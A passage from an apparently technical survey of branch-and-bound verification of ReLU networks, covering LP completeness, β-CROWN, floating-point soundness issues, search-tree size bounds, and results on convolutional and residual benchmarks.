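In a full leaf, every neuron has a fixed phase, so each ReLU either outputs 0 or passes its input on. The first layer's pre-activations are affine functions of the inputs (weighted sums plus a constant), so its outputs are affine too, and so are the next layer's pre-activations. The same holds for every later layer, so y is a single affine function of the inputs. Each split constraint is then a linear inequality on the inputs, and these inequalities and the input box together define a polyhedron.

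Since no triangles are left, the LP is exact. If the polyhedron contains any inputs, the solver returns the minimum of y and an input that attains it. This input satisfies all the split constraints, so the real network has the same phases there and produces the same y. If the minimum is positive, the search closes the leaf. If it is 0 or less, the input is a counterexample. If the solver finds that the polyhedron is empty, the search discards the leaf.

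Bunel and colleagues note that a verifier can also add y ≤ 0 to the constraints and check only whether any point satisfies them all. An empty leaf and a leaf with a positive minimum then give the same result, since neither contains such a point.

Their general definition of branch and bound requires subproblems that do not overlap. Their ReLU split does not quite meet this requirement, because z ≤ 0 and z ≥ 0 both allow z = 0. The overlap is harmless because both children assign the same y to an input with z = 0, so the search only considers that input twice. A gap between the children would be worse, because the search could miss a counterexample there.

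Xu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues write the inactive case as z < 0, which removes the overlap in the definition. But LP solvers do not handle strict inequalities, so in practice both children include the boundary z = 0.

### The eight patterns of the example

In the example network, the verifier initially treats all three neurons as unstable, so there are at most eight full leaves. The table shows the results of an LP and plain bound propagation for each leaf, with four patterns combined in the last row.

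| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Inputs | Minimum of y by LP | Bound by plain propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive | Inactive | Active | −1 ≤ x ≤ 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Active | Inactive | Active | 0 ≤ x ≤ 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| Active | Active | Active | 0.5 ≤ x ≤ 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Inactive | Active | Active | None | Empty | −0.9 |
| Either | Either | Inactive | None | Empty | 0.7 |

Only three patterns can occur, because neuron 1 cannot be inactive while neuron 2 is active, and neuron 3 is always active. The three input ranges meet at x = 0, where the formulas on both sides give y = 0.6, and at x = 0.5, where they give y = 0.1. The smallest LP value is 0.1, which is the true minimum.

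Empty patterns can far outnumber the others. If a network has a single input variable, 20 neurons in its first layer change phase at no more than 20 points, which divide the input range into at most 21 intervals. But these neurons have 2²⁰ possible phase patterns, about a million.

### Full leaves that bound propagation cannot close

Plain bound propagation computes the correct affine function in a full leaf, but minimises it over the whole input box instead of the polyhedron. This makes two of the bounds in the table negative. If the search reaches those leaves, it has no neuron left to split and can't finish the proof, although the specification holds with a margin of 0.1.

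Xu and colleagues proved that branch and bound on ReLU phases is incomplete if plain bound propagation is its only bounding method. Their counterexample is the function max(0, x) − max(0, x) on [−1, 1]. Its output is always 0, and the verifier has to prove that it is never negative. Mao and colleagues later used the same function to show the weakness of the triangle relaxation.

Splitting both neurons gives four leaves. When the phases agree, the output is x − x or 0 − 0, and propagation correctly returns 0. When only the first neuron is active, the output formula is x, and when only the second is active, it is −x. Both formulas have a minimum of −1 over the whole box. The verifier takes the smallest of the four bounds, so it returns −1, which does not settle the question.

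Adding 0.5 to the output raises the true minimum to 0.5, but propagation still returns −0.5. Propagation can therefore fail even when the true minimum is not exactly at the threshold.

In the two leaves where the neurons have different phases, the splits contradict each other, because the same x would have to be negative for one neuron and non-negative for the other. Bound propagation never compares the two conditions, so it does not detect the contradiction. Optimising the slopes cannot help either, because a full leaf has no slopes to choose.

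### Checking the leaves with an LP

Xu and colleagues added an LP to restore completeness, and proved that the search is complete if the LP detects every empty leaf. They assumed in the proof that propagation is already exact on nonempty leaves, because the network is linear there. But in the second row of the table, propagation gives −0.4 instead of 0.1, because it takes the minimum at x = 1, which is outside the leaf. The LP therefore has to bound the nonempty leaves too.

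The program in the same paper does this when it reaches 12,000 unproved subproblems, a limit set by the graphics card's memory. It solves an LP for each one, which detects empty subproblems and improves the bounds of the others. If an LP closes a subproblem, the program then tries the parent, since closing the parent removes everything below it.

The list might never reach 12,000 in a small network, so this limit alone does not ensure completeness. Xu and colleagues also say that the verifier should call the LP once it has split every unstable neuron. In the counterexample, this happens after only four leaves.

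### Letting the multipliers grow

β-CROWN can decide the full leaves without an LP solver, by using its multipliers for the split constraints. In the second row of the table, y is 0.6 − x and the relevant constraint is x ≤ 0.5. Adding β(x − 0.5) with β = 1 gives exactly 0.1 for every x, so the leaf closes.

The fourth row, which contains no input, has y = 0.1 + x and the constraints x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0.5. Their penalty terms are β₁x and β₂(0.5 − x), and neither could be positive at an input that satisfied both constraints. But when both multipliers equal the same positive β, the terms sum to 0.5β for every x, so no input can satisfy both constraints. Increasing the multipliers can then raise the bound without limit. For example, β₁ = t and β₂ = t + 1 give a bound of 0.6 + 0.5t for any t ≥ 0.

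Linear programming duality guarantees that every empty leaf has multipliers with this effect. Wang and colleagues run the network on actual inputs to get an upper bound on the minimum, and they detect an empty leaf when its lower bound rises above that upper bound. However, the verifier can discard any leaf with a positive lower bound, whether or not it knows the leaf is empty. In this case, t = 0 already gives a bound of 0.6.

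Xu and colleagues' counterexample changes slightly if both constraints include the boundary. The two leaves with different phases then contain only the input x = 0, so their dual values do not grow without limit. With 0.5 added to the output, the best multipliers give 0.5, which is exact.

### What a fixed number of steps guarantees

Wang and colleagues proved that β-CROWN with branch and bound is complete, but the proof assumes that gradient ascent converges at every full leaf. Convergence is possible because β is the only variable left to optimise there, which makes the bound concave. The proof uses a line search, which adjusts the size of each step, to avoid depending on a preset step size.

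The experiments ran the Adam optimizer for 20 steps. The step size for β started at 0.05 and shrank by 2% after each step. If the gradient stays constant, each Adam step changes a multiplier by about the step size, so a multiplier that starts at 0 can reach only about 0.83 in 20 steps.

For the fourth row of the table, this would be enough. With the other multipliers at 0, the bound is −0.9 + 1.5β₂ until β₂ reaches 1, so it becomes positive when β₂ passes 0.6. If we divide neuron 2's incoming weight and bias by 10 and multiply its outgoing weight by 10, the network computes the same function, but β₂ has to pass 6 before the bound becomes positive. After 20 steps the bound is still about −0.78, so the leaf stays open although it is empty.

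Stopping the ascent early may make the program do unnecessary work or fail to reach an answer, but it does not affect soundness, because missing an empty leaf cannot make the program accept a false specification. To guarantee an answer, the program needs to continue the ascent at full leaves or call an LP solver. Wang and colleagues report that most runs either finish or time out before splitting every unstable neuron, so this rarely matters in practice.

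### Rounding errors

Rounding can change the decision at a leaf, although it does not change the number of possible splits. LP solvers accept points that violate a constraint by less than a small tolerance, so a solver may find a point in an empty leaf. It may also return an input for which it computes a slightly negative y but the network computes a slightly positive one. The verifier cannot resolve such a disagreement at a full leaf by splitting again.

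These errors can be large enough to exploit. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) efficiently finds inputs to a trained network that refute a complete verifier's robustness claims. It also constructs networks on which an incomplete verifier gives wrong results.

More careful arithmetic in the verifier would not remove every problem. As Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) point out in *No Soundness in the Real World*, verifiers reason about a network that computes with real numbers, while the deployed network rounds, so its output can depend on the precision and order of operations. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 0 in single precision but 1 in double precision. In double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ is 0 if the computer rounds down and works from left to right, but reordering it as 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1.

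Szász and colleagues built networks that detect such differences and change their behaviour in a chosen computing environment. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. These networks were designed as attacks, so the result does not show how often ordinary networks behave differently from their verified versions.

A verifier could instead analyse the program's floating-point operations directly, but this is much harder. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports results for eight software verifiers on 912 tasks. In its basic configuration, ESBMC answered 162 correctly and none incorrectly, but ran out of time or memory on the other 750. CBMC answered 371 correctly but wrongly rejected another 121.

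### A minimum of exactly zero

If the minimum of y is exactly 0, the specification fails, because y has to be positive. With exact arithmetic, the LP at a full leaf would find an input where y is 0. Rounded arithmetic may not distinguish 0 from a tiny positive or negative number.

Suppose the example's output were 0.6 − h, so that y is 0 for every x from 0.5 to 1. In double precision, y is exactly 0 at x = 1 if the program computes z₃ as (a − b) + 0.1, but about −1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ if it computes (a + 0.1) − b. Xu and colleagues require only y ≥ 0, so the first program passes at this input and the second fails.

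Gradient ascent may also fail to prove y ≥ 0 because its bound can approach 0 from below without reaching it. Bunel and colleagues' general algorithm stops when its upper and lower bounds on the minimum differ by at most a small ε, so it may not determine the minimum's sign if the minimum is within ε of 0. Wang and colleagues' program has a similar tolerance.

### Time and memory limits

The limit of 2ᵏ leaves is a poor guide to how long a run will take. Wang and colleagues report an average of about 510,000 branches on the Base network, which has 3,172 ReLUs. That many branches would be enough to try every combination of phases for only about 18 of them. Their program also stops if its list of subproblems reaches a memory limit.

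If the search is interrupted, the lowest bound among the remaining subproblems is still a valid lower bound on y. Complete verifiers can therefore also serve as incomplete ones, as in Wang and colleagues' three-minute tests. On the MNIST network, β-CROWN verified 70.5% of the images, taking an average of 21 seconds per image. A method based on semidefinite programming, which uses a tighter but much slower convex relaxation, verified 43.4% and took over 20 hours per image.

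### Activation functions that stay curved

The termination proof relies on the ReLU being linear on each side of 0. Smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid and GeLU have no point that divides them into two linear pieces. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) extended α,β-CROWN to these functions with a method called GenBaB. GenBaB cuts a neuron's interval [l, u] at some point p and relaxes the function separately on [l, p] and [p, u].

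The function x², which also occurs in some of their networks, shows why the error remains. On [−1, 1], the best parallel lines above and below the curve are y = 1 and y = 0, so the gap is 1. After the interval is cut at 0, the lines on [0, 1] are y = x and y = x − 0.25, with a gap of 0.25. Each further halving of the interval divides the gap by four, so it never reaches zero.

The search may therefore have to split the same neuron repeatedly on one path, so the number of neurons no longer limits the depth of the tree. If the minimum of y is positive, enough splits can in principle reduce the error below that minimum, but the number needed depends on the size of the minimum and on how strongly the functions curve. If the minimum is 0, any finite number of splits may be too few. The number of neurons also doesn't limit the depth when a verifier splits by halving input intervals, even in a ReLU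 network, because it can halve the same interval any number of times.

The choice of cut point p also matters. GenBaB looks for the cut that minimizes the total area between the upper and lower lines on the two sides. For a ReLU, a cut at 0 makes this area zero. For other functions, GenBaB computes good cuts before verification and stores them in a table. On one GeLU network, GenBaB verified 82 of 100 problems with these cuts and 74 when it always cut in the middle.

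GenBaB stops when it has closed every subproblem or reached its time limit, which was 300 seconds in most of the experiments. Splitting was still very useful even though the number of possible splits is not finite. On 100 difficult CIFAR-10 problems for a network with sine activations, α,β-CROWN verified 4 without splitting, and GenBaB verified 60 with it.

Some networks combine ReLUs with smooth functions. If the verifier splits only the ReLUs, the search still has finitely many leaves, but the leaves are no longer exact because the smooth functions still need a relaxation. Shi and colleagues compared this approach with GenBaB, which can also split the smooth functions, on a benchmark about planning the operation of power plants. An attack found a counterexample for one of the 23 problems. Splitting only ReLUs proved 18 or 21 of the other 22, depending on how the verifier chose which neurons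 to split, while GenBaB proved them all.

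## How the tree grows with the number of undecided neurons

With k undecided neurons, the search tree has at most 2ᵏ leaves, so one more undecided neuron can double the work. With 50 undecided neurons, the full tree has about 10¹⁵ leaves. Real trees are usually far smaller. Swisa and Katz train a program to choose splits by penalising each choice in proportion to the share of the full subtree that the search then had to explore. With 50 undecided neurons, a choice that led to a million splits would receive a penalty of only about one billionth.

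In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017), one convolutional MNIST network had 4,804 ReLUs, of which 121 were unstable on average. A full tree over those 121 would have more than 10³⁶ leaves, but the solver took 3.5 seconds per problem on average. Solving time correlated more closely with the number of unstable neurons than with the total number of ReLUs. It also depended on how many wrong labels the solver could rule out in advance.

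### Counting the patterns that can occur

Trees stay so far below the limit partly because many activation patterns, as in the example network, cannot be produced by any input. In a single layer with two inputs, each neuron changes phase along a straight line. The nth line crosses at most n − 1 earlier lines, which cut it into at most n pieces. Each piece divides one existing region in two, so the nth line adds at most n regions. A hundred neurons therefore give at most 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 5,051 regions, although there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, possible phase patterns.

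With d inputs, the lines become flat surfaces of dimension d − 1. *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) uses a 1975 formula by Zaslavsky for the maximum number of regions:

C(k, 0) + C(k, 1) + … + C(k, d).

Here C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the k neurons. A single layer can reach this maximum. For a fixed d, the sum grows roughly like kᵈ instead of 2ᵏ. With five inputs, as in ACAS Xu, a layer of 50 neurons has at most about 2.4 million patterns that contain an input.

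If d is at least k, the sum includes every C(k, i) and equals 2ᵏ, so the formula allows every pattern. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, so this is the case for any layer with up to 3,072 unstable neurons. The true number of patterns may still be smaller, because the surfaces may not cross inside the small region around one image.

### What depth adds

A small number of inputs limits the patterns much less in a deep network. Suppose each layer takes a number x in [0, 1] and computes

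2 max(0, x) − 4 max(0, x − 0.5).

This function rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, so it folds the interval in half. The first ReLU is always active and the second is unstable. In a stack of 20 such layers, the 20 unstable neurons can take all 2²⁰ phase patterns as the single input varies, compared with at most 21 if they were all in one layer.

The earlier limit on the number of linear pieces likewise grows exponentially with depth. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves that, for networks of arbitrary depth, deciding whether any input value gives output 0 is NP-complete, even with one input neuron and at most four neurons per layer.

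*Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) points out that a network can have more activation patterns than linear pieces, because neighbouring patterns may give the same linear function. For example, max(0, x) − max(0, x) has two patterns but only one piece, since it is zero everywhere. The two counts are usually close.

All these formulas give the same answer for every network with the same layer sizes, so they cannot be used to distinguish an easy trained network from a hard one. In *Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks*, Serra and Ramalingam (2018) therefore estimate the number of pieces from the trained weights. Exact counting takes too long, so they sample activation patterns with a mixed-integer solver and derive lower bounds that hold with a chosen probability.

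### From patterns to leaves

The tree can have fewer or more leaves than the number of patterns that contain an input. A single leaf can cover many patterns if its bound is already positive. In the example network, three of the eight patterns contain inputs, but the proof needed only two leaves. The tree can also have more leaves than this number, because a relaxation may not detect that a subproblem contains no inputs, and the search may then keep splitting it.

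If the verifier detects every empty subproblem immediately, the number of patterns that contain an input, N, limits the size of the tree. If we also ignore subproblems that contain only points where some z is exactly 0, every subproblem the search splits contains at least one of these N patterns. Each pattern lies on a single path from the root, and that path has at most k splits, so the tree has at most kN splits.

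In a network with one hidden layer, every split constraint is linear in the inputs, so an LP always detects empty subproblems. With 100 neurons and two inputs, the search therefore makes at most 505,100 splits, even if it chooses neurons badly.

### A model based on the gap

The size of the tree can also be estimated without k. Suppose the bound at the root has to rise by a gap G, and every split raises it by at least g in both children. Each path then closes after at most G/g splits, rounded up. This model is simplified, but it shows why similar problems can have very different trees. With g = 0.1, a gap of 1 allows up to ten levels and 1,024 leaves. Halving the gap to 0.5 halves the levels to five and reduces the maximum number of leaves to its square root, 32.

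In the example network, splitting neuron 2 and refreshing the intervals raises the bound on y by 0.25 in both children, from −0.15 to 0.10, so the model correctly predicts one level and two leaves.

In this model, the number of unstable neurons affects the size of the tree only through G and g. A larger ε usually widens the gap by making more neurons unstable, enlarging the triangles of those already unstable, and lowering the true minimum of y. Bunel and colleagues made test problems with different values of ε for the same convolutional network and concluded that difficulty depends on both ε and network size.

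The model can also allow for uneven splits. If each split gains 0.3 in both children, closing a gap of 1 takes four levels and 16 leaves. If it gains 0.1 in one child and 0.5 in the other, the total gain is the same, but the tree has 26 leaves and its longest path has ten splits. If both children gained only 0.1, every path would have ten splits and the tree would have 1,024 leaves.

*Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses much the same model to skip subproblems. It predicts the depth at which a path will close by extrapolating the average gain per split. For example, if the bound rises from −1 to −0.6 over four splits, the predicted depth is ten. The verifier then imposes all the missing splits at once and checks the subproblem at that depth. If the prediction is wrong, it corrects the estimate and tries again. The verifier still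 has to examine the other side of every split it skipped.

On five networks, this reduced the average running time by 17% to 29% compared with α,β-CROWN. In the worst case it was 16.7% slower, because predicting too great a depth forces the search to backtrack. A version that doubled its step size without using the gains saved only about 4%. The size of past gains helps predict depth, though not reliably.

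### Where the model fails

The gain g can be zero. As shown earlier, if the chosen neuron has its correct output in the relaxation's false counterexample, one child can keep the parent's bound. The model then gives no limit on the tree's size, although the tree still has at most 2ᵏ leaves.

With the propagation bounds of α,β-CROWN, the gain can be negative, because the verifier optimises its lines separately for each subproblem. Ren and colleagues found that the bound fell in only 0.1% to 3.4% of steps from parent to child, depending on the network. But a fall near the root affects every path below it, and on a four-layer MNIST network, 27.7% of paths included at least one fall.

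Gains may also shrink, since a good splitting rule chooses the most useful neurons first. Suppose the first split gains 0.1 in both children and each later split gains 10% less than the one before. A gap of 0.5 then takes seven levels instead of the five needed with constant gains, or 128 leaves instead of 32. A gap of 0.9 takes 22 levels instead of nine, or about 4.2 million leaves instead of 512. A gap of 1 would never close, because the gains add up to less than 1 however many splits there are. In a real network, the path would still end once every phase was fixed.

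The gain from one split also depends on the others. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the root has a bound of −2.1 and its children have bounds of −2 and −1.8. The smaller gain is 0.1, and at that rate the tree would need a depth of 21 to bring the bound to zero. But at the next level the four bounds are 0.4, 0.4, −0.3 and −1.4, so two subproblems are closed.

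The subproblem with the bound of −1.4 contains a real counterexample, so splitting could never have made every bound positive. The model applies only to specifications that hold. When a specification fails, the size of the tree depends on how soon the search reaches a counterexample. Zhang and colleagues first visit the subproblems that seem most likely to contain one, which saves two visits in this example and made some runs on CIFAR-10 up to 80 times faster. When the specification holds, the verifier must close every leaf, so the order of visits doesn't change the tree as long as the verifier bounds and splits each subproblem in the same way.

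### Easy, medium and hard problems on one network

Trees for the same network can differ greatly in size. Xu and colleagues tested their verifier on three groups of problems for the CIFAR-10 Base network. The problems came from *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification*, which generated them using a binary search and BaBSR, the LP-based verifier of Bunel and colleagues. They are grouped by how long BaBSR took on them. Both verifiers in the table had a limit of 3,600 seconds per problem.

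| Group | BaBSR's time | Mean branches, BaBSR | Timeouts, BaBSR | Mean branches, Xu and colleagues | Timeouts, Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Under 800 s | 585 | 0% | 2,589 | 0% |
| Medium | 800 to 2,400 s | 1,471 | 0% | 9,233 | 0% |
| Hard | Over 2,400 s | 1,843 | 35.2% | 96,755 | 13.0% |

Xu and colleagues' verifier needed 37 times as many branches for the hard problems as for the easy ones, which is only about five more levels in a balanced tree. If each split narrowed the gap by 0.1, a gap about 0.5 wider would be enough to cause this difference.

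The BaBSR figures understate this growth, with only about three times as many branches for the hard problems as for the easy ones. BaBSR took about 0.9 seconds per branch on the easy problems. At that speed it can examine only about 4,000 branches in an hour, so any larger tree ends in a timeout. The faster verifier could finish many of these larger trees, so its figures include more of the growth.

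Its own average for the hard group is probably too low as well. If the average includes the timed-out runs, it counts only the branches they examined before the limit. If it leaves them out, as *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification* did in its branch averages, it probably omits the largest trees. Xu and colleagues do not say which they did, but the speeds suggest that they included the timed-out runs. Their verifier examined about 220 branches per second on the easy and medium problems. Dividing the hard group's mean branches by its mean time gives about 150 per second. If the branch average covered only the finished runs, which took about 190 seconds on average, the speed would be about 510 per second. This comparison is not conclusive, because larger trees fill the graphics card's batches better and might run faster.

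Timeouts also distort the average time. Each one counts as 3,600 seconds, and together they account for about 470 of the 634 seconds in the hard group's mean. A longer limit would therefore raise the mean even if the verifier solved more problems.

The groups also do not show what made a problem hard, because they reflect BaBSR's running time rather than ε or the number of unstable neurons. Xu and colleagues use BaBSR's splitting rule, so the same problems are likely to be hard for both verifiers.

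The total number of ReLUs does not explain the differences between networks either. Ren and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN's tree size was 2,535 on an MNIST network with 1,024 ReLUs, but only 877 on a CIFAR-10 network with 6,244. The real difference may be larger, because α,β-CROWN settled only 53 of 100 problems on the smaller network within the time limit, compared with 71 on the larger one.

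### Networks that force a large tree

No splitting rule can keep the tree to polynomial size for every network unless NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. A finished tree is a proof that the specification holds, and a computer can check it leaf by leaf in time polynomial in the size of the tree and the network. Because proving such specifications is coNP-hard, polynomial-size trees for all of them would imply that NP = coNP.

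For the triangle LP, a direct argument shows that some trees must be exponential, without any unproved assumption. Take n inputs, each in [−1, 1], and let y be 0.1 plus the sum of

max(0, xᵢ) − max(0, xᵢ)

over all the inputs. The network has 2n unstable neurons, and y is always 0.1.

If the search has split neither neuron of some input xᵢ in a nonempty subproblem, the triangle relaxations allow xᵢ = 0 with a difference of −0.5, and the differences for the other inputs can all be 0. The LP bound is then at most −0.4, so the subproblem stays open. Every nonempty leaf must therefore have a split on at least one of the two neurons for each of the n inputs.

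There are 2ⁿ points at which every xᵢ is either −0.5 or 0.5. A split on either neuron of xᵢ separates the points with xᵢ = −0.5 from those with xᵢ = 0.5, so no two of these points can end in the same leaf. The tree therefore has at least 2ⁿ leaves, whichever neurons the search splits and even if it refreshes every interval. With 30 inputs and 60 unstable neurons, the tree has more than a billion leaves. If the verifier refreshes intervals, the gap model is exact here, because each useful split gains 0.5 and the gap is 0.5n − 0.1.

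This lower bound depends on the relaxation. If the relaxation also required the two neurons in each pair to have equal outputs, the verifier would prove the specification without any splits.

Lower bounds from integer programming can also apply to phase splitting. The link is a small construction that *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* uses to turn logical formulas into networks. For x in [0, 1], the expression

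x − max(0, 2x − 1)

is 0 if x is 0 or 1, and positive in between. The triangle lets the ReLU output any value up to x, so in the relaxation the expression can be 0 for every x. Once the search splits the ReLU, the expression can be 0 only at x = 0 in the inactive child and only at x = 1 in the active child. The split therefore has the same effect as fixing a 0-or-1 variable in an integer program.

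Adding these expressions for all the inputs gives an output y that is 0 only if every input is 0 or 1. Suppose the input region is a polyhedron that contains no point whose coordinates are all 0 or 1, and the verifier keeps its original intervals. The search then closes a subproblem exactly when an integer-programming solver would find its LP infeasible. If proving that an integer program has no solution takes an exponentially large tree, so does verifying the corresponding network.

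*Lower bound on size of branch-and-bound trees for solving lot-sizing problem* (2021) surveys integer programs that need exponential trees when each split fixes a single variable. Some of them have polynomial trees if a split can use a weighted sum of several variables. However, *Lower Bounds on the Size of General Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Dey, Dubey and Molinaro, 2021) constructs packing, covering and travelling-salesman problems that need exponential trees even with these more general splits. It also shows that the tree for another integer program remains exponential after Gaussian noise is added to the coefficients, so the difficulty does not depend on their exact values.

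Soltanalian's result about noisy networks covers every exact verifier, not only tree searches, but depends on an unproved assumption. The proof starts from 3-SAT formulas with m clauses that either have a solution or leave at least a tenth of the clauses unsatisfied under every assignment. Telling these two cases apart is NP-hard. In the corresponding one-hidden-layer network, the maximum output is at least m/60 above a threshold in the first case and at least m/60 below it in the second. Random noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005) on every weight and bias shifts the output by an amount that grows with m, but is usually smaller than m/60. The noise changes the answer with probability at most e^(−m/8).

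## Tree size in convolutional and residual networks

Two networks with the same number of unstable neurons can need search trees of very different sizes, because their connections determine which neurons a split can affect. In a convolutional network, a split mostly affects nearby neurons. In a residual network, errors from earlier layers can bypass the split neuron.

### Why convolution makes splits local

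A convolutional layer applies the same small filters at many positions in an image, and each neuron holds the result of one filter at one position. Base, the CIFAR-10 network from Lu and Kumar's work on learned splitting rules, has eight filters in its first layer and applies each at 256 positions, which gives 2,048 neurons. The second layer has 1,024 neurons, and the third, which is fully connected, has 100.

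A first-layer neuron in Base takes input from a patch of 4 × 4 pixels in three colours, or 48 of the 3,072 input values. Its patch overlaps those of at most 71 other neurons in the layer. At least 1,976 others share no inputs with it, so splitting it cannot narrow their intervals. Its output goes to at most 64 neurons in the second layer. The effect then spreads to all 100 neurons in the third layer, but each of these sums 1,024 values, and the split changes only a few of them.

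A convolutional layer applies the same filters at every position, so similar patches give similar pre-activations. If a filter's result is close to 0 in one part of a clear sky, it is probably close to 0 in the rest of the sky, so many neurons can be unstable and have errors of similar size. Suppose 1,000 unstable neurons each lower the bound on y by 0.001, and the bound has to rise by 0.5. Even if each split removes its neuron's whole error in both children, every path needs 500 splits. Real searches on convolutional networks often finish within a few dozen branches, so the errors that matter must usually be much less evenly spread.

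The exponential worst case also occurs in networks with shared weights. The network from the previous section that forces at least 2ⁿ leaves is convolutional, since it applies the same two ReLUs to every input and sums the results.

Locality makes verification much easier when only a few pixels can change. VGG-16, an image classifier, has about 13.6 million ReLUs, 3.2 million of them in the first layer. Its filters cover 3 × 3 pixels, so changing one pixel affects only 576 neurons in the first layer and 1,600 in the second. All the other neurons in those layers have fixed values, so they are stable.

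### How a skip connection carries errors past a ReLU

A residual block adds its input to the output of its layers. The input therefore reaches the next block along two routes, one through the block's ReLUs and one around them, called the skip connection.

Two small blocks in a row can compute the largest of three numbers x₁, x₂ and x₃, each in [0, 1]:

v = x₂ + max(0, x₁ − x₂)
s = v + max(0, x₃ − v)

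The first line is the network for max(x₁, x₂) from earlier, where the triangle allows v to reach 1.5 instead of 1. The second neuron's pre-activation, x₃ − v, then has the interval [−1.5, 1]. Its triangle adds another 0.4, so the relaxation allows s to reach 1.9, although the true maximum is 1. The table shows the upper bound on s after each possible first split, with refreshed intervals.

| Split | Inactive child | Active child |
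|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Second neuron | 1.5 | 1 |
| First neuron | 1.5 | 1.5 |

In the child where the second neuron is inactive, s equals v, and the first neuron's error of 0.5 reaches the output unchanged. In the active child, v cancels out and s equals x₃, so the bound is exact. Without the skip connection, s would be max(0, x₃ − v), and the inactive child's output would be 0 regardless of the error in v.

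The errors add up with more blocks of this kind. If U is the upper bound on a block's input, the upper bound on its output is U + 1/(U + 1). After ten blocks, the relaxation's upper bound is about 4.0, while the true maximum is still 1. Splitting the last neuron lowers the bound to 1 in the active child but only to 3.8 in the inactive one, because the errors from the other nine blocks remain.

The size of the tree then depends heavily on the order of the splits. Suppose the verifier has to prove that the output of the ten blocks never exceeds 1.2. If it always splits the last open neuron, the active child closes immediately each time and the tree has 11 leaves. If it splits the neurons from first to last, no branch closes until the verifier has split all ten, and the tree has 1,024 leaves.

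This example also shows why late neurons are more likely to be unstable. The computed interval for each new pre-activation is [−U, 1], and U grows from block to block. A late neuron whose true range lies on one side of 0 may therefore still have an interval that includes 0.

### How many neurons are unstable

On average, 2.5% of the ReLUs were unstable in the MNIST network from the 2017 work on mixed-integer programming, compared with 13% to 26% in the 6,244-ReLU network on which Zhou and colleagues timed their clipping method. The layer sizes of both convolutional networks fit the same design of 16 filters, then 32 filters, then 100 fully connected neurons, applied to images of different sizes. The difference in the share of unstable ReLUs must therefore come mainly from the data, the training and the choice of ε.

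The competition reports of 2025 and 2026 give the number of parameters and inputs for residual networks, but not the number of unstable neurons. The number of parameters is a poor substitute because a convolutional filter reuses the same few weights at every position, while each position adds a ReLU.

A benchmark called Relusplitter changes the number of unstable neurons without changing what the network computes. As Ladner and colleagues describe, it takes an existing problem and makes stable neurons unstable. One way to do this uses the fact that, for any number c,

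z = c + max(0, z − c) − max(0, c − z).

If an active neuron has the interval [1, 3] and c is 2, the right-hand side has two unstable neurons, each with the interval [−1, 1]. The right-hand side still equals z, but at z = 2 the relaxation allows any value from 1.5 to 2.5.

In 2025, α,β-CROWN solved 78% of the Relusplitter problems, and no other tool solved more than 35%. In 2026, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck both solved all 120 problems in a new selection. SuperSimple, which never splits, solved 43%.

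### Branch counts on Base, Wide and Deep

Lu and Kumar's other two networks, Wide and Deep, are larger than Base. Wide has twice as many filters, and Deep has four convolutional layers instead of two. Wang and colleagues ran β-CROWN on 100 problems for each network, with a limit of one hour per problem. The table shows their results with De Palma and colleagues' splitting rule, the stronger of the two they tried.

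| Network | ReLUs | Mean branches | Mean time (s) | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3,172 | 208,018 | 118 | 3% |
| Wide | 6,244 | 116,913 | 78 | 2% |
| Deep | 6,756 | 41 | 5.7 | 0% |

Deep, the network with the most ReLUs, had by far the smallest trees, but most of this difference comes from five problems that timed out, three on Base and two on Wide. If each timeout counts as 3,600 seconds, these problems account for more than 90% of the total time on each of those networks. The other problems took an average of about 10.5 seconds on Base and 6.4 on Wide, close to Deep's 5.7. The timeouts probably distort the mean branch counts just as much, because a run that lasts an hour can examine millions of branches.

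How Lu and Kumar chose the problems probably explains part of the rest. They set a separate ε for each image by binary search with the LP-based BaBSR. LPs take longer to solve for a larger network, so BaBSR can only finish a smaller tree in the same time. Wang and colleagues' figures for BaBSR on these problems fit this explanation.

| Network | BaBSR's mean time (s) | Mean branches | Seconds per branch | Timeouts |
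|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2,368 | 1,021 | 2.3 | 36% |
| Wide | 2,871 | 813 | 3.5 | 49% |
| Deep | 2,751 | 401 | 6.9 | 39% |

BaBSR took about equally long on all three sets of problems. It examined fewer than half as many branches on Deep as on Base, but each branch took three times as long. β-CROWN spends much less time on each branch, so a problem that was hard for BaBSR only because its LPs were slow is easy for β-CROWN.

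Better bounds also helped on Deep. De Palma and colleagues' verifier, which uses the same splitting rule as β-CROWN in this comparison, needed an average of 368 branches there, while β-CROWN needed 41. Neither verifier timed out on Deep, so timeouts do not distort these averages. Errors in the intermediate bounds compound over more layers in a deep network, which may be why optimising those bounds helped so much.

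These results therefore do not show that deeper networks are easier to verify. A larger ε would make more neurons unstable on Deep and could reverse the order. On fully connected MNIST networks, where Wang and colleagues used one ε for all the images of a network, the deeper networks were harder. With 100 neurons per layer, the share of undecided images, which β-CROWN could not verify and for which an attack found no counterexample, rose from 14.3% with five layers to 20.0% with eight. With 200 neurons per layer, it rose from 12.7% to 17.6%.

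### A residual network that did not need splitting

Wang and colleagues also tested five convolutional networks, one of them residual, on 1,000 images each. The table compares CROWN, which does not split, with β-CROWN. The upper limit is the share of images on which an attack failed.

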